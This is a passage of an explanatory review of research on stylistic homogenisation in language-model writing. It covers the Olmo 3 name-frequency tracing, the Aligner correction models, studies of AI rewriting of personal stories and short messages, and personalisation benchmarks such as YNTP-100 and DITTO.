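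To find the source, Hamilton and Mimno first checked 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021, in case the models were copying current fiction. They then searched Olmo 3's pre-training data, using a classifier to pick out the fiction. Finally, they searched the 78,958 stories in its post-training data. The table shows the rates per million words for five of the 11 words:

| Word | Olmo 3's own stories | Novels | Fiction in pre-training data | Stories in post-training data |
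|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 6,626 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 1,959 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Elias | 893 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| keeper | 714 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| Mara | 85 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |

The three names are clearly more common in the post-training stories than in the novels or the pre-training fiction. The evidence is weaker for "lighthouse", and "keeper" is rarer in the post-training stories than in the pre-training fiction. The rates in every source are far below those in Olmo 3's own stories.

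Hamilton and Mimno then split the post-training stories by stage. At least one of the 11 words appeared in 3.0% of the SFT stories, 8.0% of the DPO stories and 10.9% of the reinforcement learning stories. They cite this as evidence that preference data has an influence. However, most of the stories with these words were in the SFT data, which had 2,092, compared with 548 for DPO and 370 for reinforcement learning.

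### What the tracing doesn't prove

The DPO figure covers only the chosen answers. The pairs directly train the model to use the name Elara only if it appears less often in the rejected answers. Counting the words in the rejected stories would be a simple way to check.

Length could also affect the comparison between stages, because a story counts if it contains any of the 11 words, and a longer story has more chances to include one. Ettinger and colleagues report that in Olmo 3's preference data, before filtering, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in about a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs. If the chosen stories are also longer than the SFT stories, their length could account for some of the higher rate.

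Other language models wrote much of Olmo 3's preference data, so the words may not reflect human taste. The name Elara, for example, may have come from an earlier chatbot. In that case, the tracing shows where Olmo 3 could have picked up the habit, but not how it began.

The other three models' training data isn't public. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that all current models probably used the same preference data, but the most common character name differs between models. Elias appears 10,752 times per million words in Gemini's stories and 9 times in Claude's, while the most common name is Mara in GPT's stories and Elara in Olmo's. The lighthouse is much better evidence of a shared source, because it appears often in all four models' stories.

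Hamilton and Mimno also didn't retrain a model without these stories, which would be the most direct test of their influence. It would take less compute to give the same requests to the saved copies of Olmo 3 from before and after DPO. If the lighthouse were already common after SFT, DPO couldn't be its original source.

The paper leaves another possible explanation to future work. Many of the stories used in post-training are fan fiction or contain adult material. If alignment teaches a model to avoid copyrighted characters and sexual content, the model may fall back on the few harmless, generic stories that remain. The lighthouse keeper would then be common because he is a safe character to write about, even if no rater especially liked him.

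In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) found the same tendency to reuse names in 20 models and four languages. When they banned the usual names, the models settled on others. Training data may therefore determine which names a model favours, while the tendency to favour a few has a broader cause. The paper describes the Olmo 3 tracing as an end-to-end attribution, but until someone retrains a model to test this, it remains a plausible lead.

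### SFT, preference training and the chat format

A finished model differs from its base model in at least three ways: it has been through SFT, it has usually been through preference training, and it normally receives prompts in a chat format. Comparing the two models can't show which of these differences produced the style. Juzek and Ward attribute the favoured words to preference training partly because nobody had shown that SFT causes such overuse. But SFT on another chatbot's answers is an obvious way for a model to learn "underscore" without any raters involved.

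Comparing copies of a model saved after each training stage helps separate the effects of SFT from those of DPO, but it doesn't show why those effects occur. Li and colleagues found that the gap from human style grew at both stages. They list several possible causes, including conventional taste among raters and task-oriented prose in the SFT data, but say they can't tell from their results which are responsible.

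The chat format itself can make a model's answers less varied. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) kept each model fixed and changed only the prompt, using either the full chat template or the bare instruction. Across five models and nine tasks, the bare instruction gave more varied answers in 41 of 45 comparisons. The one model that had been through SFT but not preference training showed the same pattern in eight of its nine tasks. Removing the special markers but keeping plain "user" and "assistant" labels recovered only part of the variety. The variety scores mostly measure meaning and topic, so they are weaker evidence about style.

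The prompt format and the training also interact, so their effects are hard to separate. With chat instructions, Pangram flagged 98.6% of the texts from the post-trained Qwen2.5 7B. With raw openings, the model's detection rate was only 31 percentage points higher than its base version's. The chat prompt brings out much of the style, but the model learned how to respond to chat prompts mainly during post-training.

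## Correction models and experiments on rewriting

A correction model learns its style from whoever wrote its training corrections. Ji and colleagues trained Aligner on 50,000 triples, each made up of a question, an original answer and a corrected answer. They gathered about 27,000 questions, had open models from the Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2 families answer them, and then had human annotators and language models revise the answers. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections, human annotators 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat 7%. The editors left answers that already met the principles unchanged, which may account for the remaining 23%.

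The instructions to GPT-4 and Llama were to change as little as possible, and to change nothing if the answer was already harmless. In the instructions' worked example, however, someone asks how to embarrass a person who embarrassed them, and the sample correction replaces nearly all of the answer's wording with advice about confidence and self-worth. The human annotators first wrote a harmless answer and then a correction that was also more helpful.

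### How Aligner learns to correct

Call the question x, the original answer y₀ and the corrected answer y₁. If μ is the probability that the correction model gives to an answer, then

loss = −average of log μ(y₁ | y₀, x)

Aligner is trained with the ordinary SFT loss, except that the input includes a draft as well as a question. Ji and colleagues justify this loss by treating the chatbot and Aligner as one system. The system's chance of producing the corrected answer is a sum over every draft the chatbot might write. The recorded draft contributes one term, so raising that term raises a lower bound on the total. The chatbot's part of the term doesn't depend on Aligner's weights, so it can be left out of training, which then requires no access to the chatbot.

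Ji and colleagues first trained Aligner to copy, using examples in which the "corrected" answer was identical to the original, before training it on actual corrections. They tried using between 2% and 50% of the data for this warm-up and found that it improved the final helpfulness and harmlessness scores, but they couldn't determine the best amount.

Aligner receives an instruction to make the question-answer pair "more helpful and harmless", followed by the question and the chatbot's draft. The prompt has no field for describing the writer, the reader or the occasion.

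Ji and colleagues found a direction in Aligner's internal activity that controls how much it edits a draft. Adding more or less of it moved the output between copying and heavy rewriting, and the number of edits relative to the draft's length rose almost linearly with the amount added. A developer could in principle use this to make a corrector more conservative after training, but they didn't check how the draft's style changed.

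### What the tests measured

GPT-4 and human annotators compared answers before and after correction. The score is the corrected answers' wins minus their losses, divided by the number of comparisons. Across 11 chatbots and two sets of safety-related questions, the 7-billion-parameter Aligner scored an average of +21.9% for helpfulness and +23.8% for harmlessness. The paper's abstract gives 68.9% for helpfulness, but that figure matches the average of two other tests, on empathy and on reasoning about dialogues. On a test of honesty, the average gain was 4.0%.

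Ji and colleagues also tested code, mathematics and general knowledge, but not style or persona.

Ji and colleagues came closest to measuring style when they reported average answer lengths. They did so to show that Aligner doesn't simply make everything longer, and the average did fall for seven of the 11 chatbots. But correction also made the chatbots more alike in length. It more than tripled Claude 2's average, from 26 to 90, and cut Llama2-70B-Chat's from 286 to 210. The longest average was 10.8 times the shortest before correction and 3.2 times the shortest afterwards.

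In one of the paper's examples, a parent says that their daughter has been watching videos against the rules, and Alpaca-7B replies in 13 words that the parent should take away her tablet. Aligner expands this to about 95 words, adding an acknowledgment of the parent's anger, a recommendation to have an open conversation and a closing reminder about empathy. The new version may well be better advice, but it doesn't read like something a blunt friend would write. On the empathy test, judges preferred the corrected version of Alpaca's answers almost every time.

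A chatbot can also learn a corrector's style through training. Ji and colleagues suggest using Aligner to produce preference pairs, with the corrected answer as the chosen one and the draft as the rejected one. In one experiment, they trained models with SFT on the corrected answers or with DPO on the pairs. With Alpaca-7B, SFT raised helpfulness by 14.0%, while DPO lowered it by 51.3%. Both made the answers much less harmful. They attribute the fall in helpfulness to a drift towards cautious, less informative answers. The experiment comes close to separating the effect of DPO from the effect of the chosen answers, but it measured helpfulness rather than variety or style, so it is only weak evidence that DPO can make answers less informative than SFT does.

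### Correcting one sentence at a time

*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) corrects each sentence as the answer is being written, whereas Aligner corrects only complete answers. The chatbot writes one sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the chatbot continues from the corrected version. The loss has the same form as Aligner's, but the input also includes the corrected answer so far, and the target is a single sentence. GPT-4 and two other large models wrote the training corrections, following the rule "Rewrite the bad, improve the neutral, and keep the good."

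Lou and colleagues scored helpfulness, harmlessness and mathematics, but not style. With a 2-billion-parameter corrector, Llama2-70B-Chat gained up to 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness. An 8-billion-parameter corrector raised Llama3-70B-Instruct's mathematics score by 3.5%. After many rounds of correction, helpfulness began to fall because the answers became too wordy.

Correcting text one sentence at a time could help or harm a voice. A good sentence can be kept even if the one next to it needs rewriting. However, a casual sentence with nothing wrong in it is probably "neutral", and under the rule, neutral sentences should be improved. If the corrector leaves each of Dana's sentences alone 80% of the time, only 51% of her three-sentence messages would be left unchanged (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The real figure could be lower, because a chatbot tends to match the text it is continuing.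 Once "ya prob" has become "Yes, most likely", the next sentence is likely to be formal too.

### How a corrector could erase a voice

Aligner's loss is lowest when the model corrects each draft as its editors would have. If the editors polish 70% of casual drafts and leave 30% alone, a perfectly trained corrector does the same. Unlike a small β in RLHF and DPO, this loss does not exaggerate the majority choice, but a low sampling temperature can. Ji and colleagues ran Aligner at a temperature of 0.3 when comparing it with other methods. If a single token determined whether the model copied or polished a draft, that setting would raise the share of polished drafts from 70% to 94%.

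The outcome for Dana depends on how editors changed drafts like hers, and Aligner's training data probably contained very few. The drafts were chatbots' answers to questions, so most were already in an assistant's prose. Ji and colleagues think that Aligner falls back on copying when a draft is unfamiliar, which would leave "ya prob, what time" unchanged. It is just as possible that Aligner would treat a four-word reply as an unhelpful answer that needs more detail.

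Without information about Dana, a corrector can keep or lose the traces of her style in the chatbot's draft, but it can't restore any that the chatbot left out. Developers can therefore preserve her voice in two ways. They can train the corrector to copy everything that isn't harmful or wrong, which requires no information about her. Or they can specify in its input whose voice to write in, and train it on corrections that follow that instruction.

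### Personal stories rewritten by assistants

Most experiments on rewriting give ordinary assistants a prompt such as "improve this" instead of using trained correction models, so they are indirect evidence about Aligner. The assistants have been through every stage of post-training, and a request to improve a text invites changes that a safety corrector has no reason to make. But the tasks are similar, because in both a model receives someone's text and returns a new version, usually with no other information about the writer.

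In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. The stories averaged 244 words and came from sources such as Reddit posts, written recollections and transcribed oral histories. Each model rewrote every story under three separate instructions: improve it while preserving its meaning, just rewrite it, and improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone. Van Nuenen compared the resulting 2,700 rewrites with the originals on 13 markers of style.

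Under "improve", all three models moved all 13 markers in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31% on average and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. The markers overlap, since a text with fewer function words will usually have longer words and a more varied vocabulary, so this agreement is less remarkable than it would be for 13 independent markers. It is still striking that models from three companies agreed on contractions, pronouns and punctuation.

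The table gives the average effect size, measured as Cohen's d. Researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect.

| Model | Improve | Rewrite | Improve, preserving voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |
| Average | 1.11 | 1.16 | 0.76 |

Dropping the word "improve" made almost no difference. Asking for the author's voice cut the average effect by 32%, but 85% of the changes kept their direction. The exceptions were contractions and sentence length. With GPT and Claude, contractions rose slightly instead of falling, and sentences became shorter instead of longer.

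Van Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. This fits first-person pronouns, which the instruction hardly protected, but not contractions, which models normally remove but kept when given the instruction. A simpler reading is that models associate contractions with an informal voice, but not the rate of "I" or "the".

Telling a model to preserve the author's voice can also backfire. One writer described noticing a stranger's worrying new username on a chat server and messaging to ask if they were okay. Claude, given this instruction, added "Something inside me shifted" and a passage about quiet happiness, which made the narrator more expressive than in the original.

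The rewrites also became harder to tell apart. Van Nuenen tried to match each one to its original using word length and simple statistics about sequences of letters. This worked for 14.3% of GPT's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for guessing. These features are crude, and the study has no human editor's rewrites for comparison, so the low scores alone don't prove that the models did worse than a person would have. The narrowing of style is firmer evidence, with Claude's rewrites varying less than the originals on 45 of 58 features and a typical reduction of about a quarter.

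None of this shows that preference training is the cause. Van Nuenen says the study's design can't separate the effects of pre-training data, instruction tuning, alignment and the companies' default settings.

### Edits by people and by models

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and models revise the same text. It uses 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

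The students' revisions typically changed the rate of any part of speech by less than 5%. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%. Asking for minimal edits made little difference, as pronouns still fell by 31% to 56%. The models' revisions also shifted the meaning of the texts in a common direction, while the students' revisions shifted it in many different directions.

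Some edits changed the argument. One student concluded that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because the perks didn't outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits. This reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a language model and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o mini. Of those 55, 28 used it little or not at all for the text itself, and their essays resembled those of the group without access. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the result. Their essays were 69% more likely to take a neutral position.

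The trial randomised access to the model, but people chose how much to use it. Someone with no strong view on money may have been more willing to let the model write, so the increase in neutral essays isn't necessarily an effect of the model. The comparison of revisions doesn't have this problem, because every essay went to the student and to all three models for revision.

Abdulhai and colleagues offer an explanation close to Ding and Ito's. Companies train models to win approval from people in general, without a way to learn what each person wants, and this may favour text that most readers find convincing. Abdulhai and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

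### What polishing removes from short messages

Stories and essays are much longer than Dana's texts, but Chen and Chen (2026) studied mostly short messages, including tweets and online comments, in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*. People had already rated the messages for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and distress. Four open models polished the messages, and a separate classifier trained on human messages estimated each quality in the original and polished versions. The share of the signal kept is the correlation between the polished-text estimates and the human ratings, divided by the same correlation for the original text.

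The results for two of the models show how much depends on the model and on the request:

| Model and request | Tokens changed | Toxicity signal kept | Politeness signal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, fix grammar only | 3% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B, polish | 10% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B, polish but keep the exact tone | 2% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B, make more professional | 29% | 60% | 81% |
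| Llama-3.1-8B, fix grammar only | 6% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, polish | 36% | 42% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, polish but keep the exact tone | 37% | 64% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, make more professional | 63% | 28% | 42% |

Across all the models and requests, the toxicity signal fell by 9.7 percentage points and the politeness signal by 7.8 points for every 10% of tokens changed. The signals for irony, empathy, positive or negative sentiment, and topic each fell by less than one point. Rewording alone doesn't explain the loss, because when Chen and Chen translated the messages into German and back, 21% of the tokens changed but 92% of the toxicity signal remained.

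Polishing removed the toxicity signal mainly by deleting the features that usually convey it. Among messages containing each feature, Llama removed all the profanity from 82%, all the repeated punctuation from 84%, and lengthened words, such as "sooo", from 55%. Many users would want a polisher to remove insults, so losing the toxicity signal is partly the intended result. That reasoning applies less to lengthened words, which are often just part of how someone texts.

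Chen and Chen then tested whether a reader could learn to compensate for polishing. They retrained the classifier on messages polished by Llama, and it recovered only 39% of the lost toxicity signal. The rest was unrecoverable because polishing had made messages that differed in hostility nearly identical. Similarly, a reader who knew that Dana used a polisher still couldn't tell Dana's "ya prob" from a stranger's "yes, probably" if polishing made them identical.

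The grammar results seem to conflict with those of Abdulhai and colleagues, who found large changes even when the requests were restrained. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Chen and Chen told the models to fix grammar, spelling and punctuation and change nothing else, while the models revising the student essays also had an expert's comments to act on. The models and text lengths differed too. Even so, a model can leave a short message almost unchanged if the request is strict enough.

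Chen and Chen say Llama largely ignored the request to keep the tone, because it changed as many tokens as it did under the ordinary request. But it kept 64% of the toxicity signal instead of 42%, so the tone request seems to have affected which words it changed. Llama also refused to rewrite 7.5% of the toxicity messages under the ordinary request and only 1.1% under the tone request. The scores exclude refusals, so the 42% and 64% figures don't cover exactly the same messages.

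### A longer trend in academic English

Writers' styles can also converge without language models. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained classifiers to guess authors' native languages from the abstracts of research papers. The better one was right 72.8% of the time for papers up to 2015 and 63.3% for papers from 2023 to 2025. Most of the drop came before 2023, and the later change was small enough to be chance. Utami and Sasano point to neural machine translation, which became widely available around 2016, although their main evidence is the timing. When they had recent language models rewrite the abstracts, accuracy fell more than it had between the two periods. Rewriting can therefore remove traces of a writer's background, but text becoming more uniform doesn't prove that language models caused the change.

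### When the writer does the correcting

An assistant may flatten someone's style because it knows too little about them. Baumler and colleagues had people correct drafts into their own style, which they knew as well as anyone could. Participants supplied details for wedding vows and other personal texts, and OpenAI's o4-mini turned these into drafts. The participants then spent at least two minutes editing each draft to sound like themselves.

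Editing brought the texts closer in style to the participant's own unassisted writing, and by more than it brought them closer to other people's writing, so participants weren't just making the drafts sound generally human. Some replaced "assistance" with "help" or "cozy" with "comfortable", and some added religious language or British spellings. But the edited texts were still much closer in style to the model's writing than to the participant's own, and they varied less between participants than the unassisted texts did.

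The participants rated their edited texts just as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future. The difference in writing tasks may have exaggerated the measured gap.

This result complicates the claim that text is bland because context is missing. These editors knew their own voices fully, but much of the model's style survived because they started from its draft and stopped when it seemed good enough. A corrector that knows Dana well could likewise leave much of a chatbot's style in a gracious paragraph. Information about the writer will probably help more if the model that writes the draft has it too.

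### Correctors that take instructions

A trained corrector can use extra information without retraining, at least when the information is simple. Ji and colleagues added an instruction to Aligner's prompt to prioritize empathy, helpfulness or harmlessness. For drafts by GPT-4, the instructed version scored 17.7% better than plain Aligner on empathy and 21.7% better on helpfulness, but only 0.2% better on harmlessness. For drafts by Llama3-70B-Instruct, the gains were 21.8%, 14.0% and 2.1%.

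These instructions describe a quality that any user might want, not a particular person. "Be more empathetic" would probably take a reply further from Dana's style. But the experiment shows that Aligner's method doesn't require a fixed prompt. Developers could add a few of the writer's earlier messages to each training triple and have editors correct the draft in that person's style. The loss would stay the same, and the corrector would learn to fix an error in Dana's reply while leaving "prob" alone. Training a second corrector on the same triples without the earlier messages would show how much that context matters.

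## Predicting how 100 real people reply

Ding and Ito trained a corrector on corrections produced from people's earlier messages. They used their benchmark, YNTP-100, to compare it with DPO, fine-tuning and several kinds of prompt at predicting what a particular person would write next. DPO and the corrector did poorly on style, and Ding and Ito suggested that correction without enough context or reasoning may produce "stylistically bland" text. Their scores give that explanation little support, because DPO hardly changed the model and the corrector's output looks broken rather than bland.

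### Five days in a shared house

The 100 participants chatted in English, Chinese or Japanese, with 33 or 34 per language. Ding and Ito invited them directly and paid them with gift cards. Each participant played a new resident in a house shared with four characters run by a language model, named DaVinci, Donatello, Michelangelo and Raffaello. The characters asked questions such as what dream the person would pursue if they suddenly had 100 million yen. Replies from the first four days served as training data, and the models had to predict the fifth day's replies.

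Real message histories would have been better evidence, but they are hard to collect without invading people's privacy. The game avoids that problem but is less realistic. Its questions cover the four scales of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a personality questionnaire, and a program checks whether each reply reveals enough about the relevant scale. If it doesn't, the character prompts the person to say more. Someone who texts like Dana might answer "travel prob" and then have to elaborate, so her replies in the game could be longer than her usual messages. The language model can also adapt the characters' tone to the person, for example by making them gentler with introverts.

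### How each method used a person's replies

A zero-shot prompt contains no examples, while a few-shot prompt contains some. The methods differed both in what they used from the first four days and in what they changed:

| Method | Material from the first four days | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | None | Nothing |
| Few-shot prompt | The person's exchanges with the characters | The prompt |
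| Few-shot prompt with style inference | The same exchanges, from which the model first worked out the person's tone and usual length | The prompt |
| Fine-tuning | The person's replies, as examples to imitate | The model's weights |
| DPO | The person's reply as the chosen answer, and the model's own output as the rejected one | The model's weights |
| Aligner | Corrections that GPT-5-mini wrote using the exchanges | The weights of a separate corrector |

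Ding and Ito also tried adding an MBTI profile to the few-shot prompt. To make up for the small amount of data, they built a second version of Aligner with 600 extra questions written by GPT-5-mini.

The training of both DPO and Aligner therefore included information about the person, but each DPO prompt contained only a character's question and didn't identify the writer. That wouldn't matter if every participant had a separate model, because all the pairs for Dana's model would contain Dana's replies. But if one model learned from everybody's pairs, nothing in the prompt would indicate whose style to use. According to the appendix, fine-tuning used data from the specific user, but it's unclear whether DPO and Aligner had a separate model for each person, so it's also unclear how much context was missing.

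### DPO left the model almost unchanged

The clearest comparison uses Qwen3-14B, an open model that Ding and Ito tested with all of these methods. The table gives its average scores for the English speakers. History similarity is the average cosine similarity between the sentence embedding of the model's reply and those of the person's earlier replies. The last column compares the model's reply with the person's real reply in the same way.

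| Method | Length similarity | Type-token ratio | History similarity | Similarity to the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.128 | 0.590 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| DPO | 0.122 | 0.585 | 0.423 | 0.389 |
| Few-shot | 0.478 | 0.830 | 0.429 | 0.439 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.519 | 0.871 | 0.418 | 0.366 |
| Aligner | 0.037 | 0.295 | 0.269 | 0.274 |

The zero-shot and DPO models differ by at most 0.006 on each of the four scores. If Dana's real reply had four words, the length scores would correspond to replies of about 31 words for the zero-shot model and 33 for the DPO model. With her earlier exchanges in the prompt, the score would correspond to a reply of about eight words. DPO also had little effect in the other languages, where length similarity went from 0.110 to 0.101 in Chinese and from 0.112 to 0.113 in Japanese.

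This suggests that DPO neither flattened Qwen's style nor made it personal. But this is inferred from averages, and two sets of replies can have similar averages and still read differently. Qwen3-14B had also been post-trained before the experiment, and these scores can't be used to determine how that earlier training affected its style.

The benchmark's main results make this harder to see because they are given as z-scores, the number of standard deviations a score lies above or below the average. A method that changes nothing gets a poor z-score if the other methods improve on the starting model. DPO matched people's style badly, as Ding and Ito say, but so did the model it started from.

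The reason DPO had so little effect is unclear because the January 2026 version of the paper doesn't give the DPO settings. The appendix has the placeholder "[Prompts and hyperparameters unchanged.]" where they should be. A high β, a low learning rate or a very short run could each produce scores like these.

The DPO loss can also fall without the model learning to write like Dana. Suppose training makes one gracious paragraph a million times less likely but doesn't change the probability of "ya prob, what time". With β = 0.1, the loss for that pair falls from 0.693 to 0.224. The freed probability would most likely go to another gracious paragraph.

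### The same kind of pair worked in an earlier experiment

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, also trained models with DPO on pairs that favoured a person's own text over the model's. Their method, DITTO, first fine-tunes the model briefly on the person's texts, which makes similar text more probable. The model then writes new answers to the same prompts, and these become the rejected answers for the next round. If the model has only switched from one gracious paragraph to another, the new one is rejected too. A small share of the pairs also favour the model's later outputs over its earlier ones.

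Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO with 16 people, who each supplied four example emails, either written from scratch or edited from a GPT-4 draft. The participants then compared emails for two new tasks without knowing which method had produced them. Across 320 comparisons, the methods won this often:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the examples | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt | 51.6% |
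| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant wrote | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with no examples | 27.3% |

The study was small, many of the participants were doctoral students, and people may prefer an email they would never have written themselves. Still, DPO on a few personal examples clearly changed what the model wrote, and participants liked the result better than what fine-tuning alone produced.

In another test, closer to the YNTP-100 setup, Shaikh and colleagues generated all the rejected answers at the start instead of renewing them during training. DITTO's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 70.1% to 57.3%. Ding and Ito also took their rejected answers from the model before training, and they describe no initial round of fine-tuning. Either difference from DITTO could have weakened their DPO, as could the unknown settings. So the near-zero effect in YNTP-100 is poor evidence that DPO can't learn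 a person's style, or that it needs more context to do so.

### Aligner's output looks broken

A length similarity of 0.037 means that one text is typically about 27 times as long as the other. For Dana's four words, that would be a reply of 108 words. The score doesn't show which text was longer, but it was probably Aligner's, because a very short reply would have a type-token ratio close to 1 and Aligner's was 0.295.

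Length probably explains part of that low ratio, but other methods in the benchmark also produced long replies and had higher ratios. A distilled DeepSeek model with a zero-shot prompt scored only 0.075 for length similarity, yet its type-token ratio was 0.543. Aligner's output was therefore probably repetitive as well as long.

The scores for meaning are also better explained by a malfunction than by blandness. A bland reply to a dinner invitation is still about dinner, so it should be roughly as close in meaning to the real reply as the model's ordinary answer is. Aligner's similarity to the real reply was 0.274, compared with 0.390 for the zero-shot model, and its history similarity fell from 0.420 to 0.269. Its length scores and type-token ratios were just as poor in Chinese and Japanese. Reading a few dozen of the corrected replies would show whether this inference is right, but the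 paper's examples don't identify any reply as Aligner's.

GPT-5-mini may have been a poor choice to write the corrections. An earlier version of the paper, which didn't yet include DPO or Aligner, tested GPT-5-mini as a predictor. Even with a person's exchanges in the prompt, its length similarity in English was only 0.250, the lowest of six models. An Aligner trained on its corrections would probably learn to write too much. That can't fully explain Aligner's score of 0.037, though, because a corrector that matched GPT-5-mini's reply lengths should have scored nearer 0.25. Too little training data or a failure to learn when to stop might account for the rest.

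Ding and Ito's measurements don't support the word "safe" in their description either. Their six scores cover meaning, shared wording, length and vocabulary, but not whether a reply is harmful.

### What the style scores leave out

Ding and Ito classify length similarity, type-token ratio and history similarity as measures of style. Only length similarity compares a stylistic feature of the predicted reply with the same feature of the person's real reply. The type-token ratio depends only on the predicted reply, and Ding and Ito treat a higher value as better for everyone. "Yes. I agree." scores 1.0 because no word repeats, even as a prediction for someone who writes long, repetitive messages. The rise from 0.590 to 0.830 with a few-shot prompt may therefore show only that the replies got shorter.

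History similarity mainly captures meaning. In English, personal information barely changed it, with scores of 0.420 for the zero-shot prompt, 0.429 for the few-shot prompt and 0.418 after fine-tuning. The effect was larger in Japanese, where the few-shot prompt raised the score from 0.480 to 0.661.

None of these scores measures how close a reply is to the assistant's default style, or whether replies written for different people have become too alike. The published results therefore can't test either part of the definition of blandness. They also include no human ratings. According to the earlier version of the paper, both human judges and GPT-5 rated the replies, but its tables give only automatic scores and GPT-5's ratings.

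The paper's case studies show that GPT-5's ratings also have problems. One participant wrote "yep making routine respectively is good for ours/", and the model predicted "yeah true." GPT-5 gave this 5 out of 5 for style, although the prediction is about a fifth as long and leaves out the point about routines. In another case, the participant wrote about cherishing time with family and friends. The prediction used "n" for "and", as the participant does, but it contained a recommendation to take photos at a party, followed by a question about whether the response was correct. GPT-5 gave this 5 for style too.

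The paper gives five cases but doesn't say which model or method produced each prediction, so they can't show how DPO or Aligner failed. The failed predictions don't sound much like an assistant. The prediction that does is the one Ding and Ito present as a success, where the participant and the model both weigh up multifunctional furniture in full, reasoned sentences. They attribute the success to a match between this person's style and the model's analytical tendency. A model can evidently score well for some people without adapting to them, so a test of blandness has to include the default style as a comparison.

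The length score may also count characters, although the appendix describes it as counting tokens. In one case, "Yes. I agree." scores 0.684 against "Let's make it easy!", which matches 13 characters divided by 19. Counting words would give 0.75.

### What the benchmark does support

Examples of a person's replies helped most models match the length of those replies. In English, six of eight models had higher length similarity with the few-shot prompt than with the zero-shot prompt. The distilled DeepSeek model's score fell from 0.075 to 0.016, and an 8-billion-parameter Instruct model's score stayed at 0.145.

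All five models that Ding and Ito fine-tuned scored higher on length than they had with either prompt. GPT-4o mini went from 0.236 with the zero-shot prompt to 0.368 with the few-shot prompt and 0.630 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning wasn't always necessary, since Qwen reached 0.584 using the few-shot prompt with style inference, compared with 0.519 after fine-tuning.

Replies that were closer to the real ones in length weren't always closer in meaning. After fine-tuning, Qwen's English replies were slightly less similar to the real ones than its zero-shot replies were. Its Chinese and Japanese replies became much more similar, with Chinese rising from 0.413 to 0.627 and Japanese from 0.189 to 0.503.

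These results are consistent with the idea that context helps, but the two prompts differ in more than context. The few-shot prompt adds the person's exchanges and also tells the model to imitate their pronouns, formality and punctuation, and to pay particular attention to length. The zero-shot prompt does none of this. Ding and Ito write in the main text that zero-shot prompting generates personalised responses, but the prompt in their appendix contains no information about the person. Testing their explanation would require running DPO or Aligner both with and without context, which they did not do.

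### Information about the person or the occasion

Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, varied the context while keeping the method fixed. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict replies by 650 English-speaking users of the social network X. The model received either no information about the user, a biography, up to 29 of the user's earlier replies, or both the biography and the replies. Another model had written the biographies from the users' replies, describing each user's opinions, formality and distinctive style. The researchers repeated the test after fine-tuning the model on replies by 3,800 other users.

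In the table, a length ratio of 1 means the predicted replies were as long overall as the real ones. Distance is the embedding distance between the predicted and real replies, so lower is better.

| Information about the user | Length ratio, before fine-tuning | Length ratio, after | Distance, before fine-tuning | Distance, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.42 | 1.00 | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| Biography | 4.91 | 0.94 | 0.513 | 0.407 |
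| Earlier replies | 1.12 | 1.09 | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Both | 1.11 | 0.96 | 0.420 | 0.397 |

Before fine-tuning, the model wrote replies nearly five times too long even when it was given a description of the user, but seeing the user's earlier replies almost fixed the problem. For example, telling a model that Dana is casual and brief may help much less than showing it an earlier reply from Dana, such as "ya prob, what time".

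After fine-tuning, the model got the overall length right without any information about the user, because it had learned from other people what replies on X look like. Much of the context missing from the original prompt was therefore about the occasion, which the model could learn without knowing who was writing. Adding the user's earlier replies then reduced the distance only from 0.418 to 0.399.

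Personal style may still matter despite that small gain, because the measures are poorly suited to detecting it. The length ratio compares overall lengths, so a model could score 1.00 by writing 12 words for everyone, even though that would be wrong for both Dana and the retired judge. The distance mostly reflects meaning. Schwager and colleagues suggest using DPO to bring predicted replies closer in meaning to users' real ones, but they didn't test preference training.

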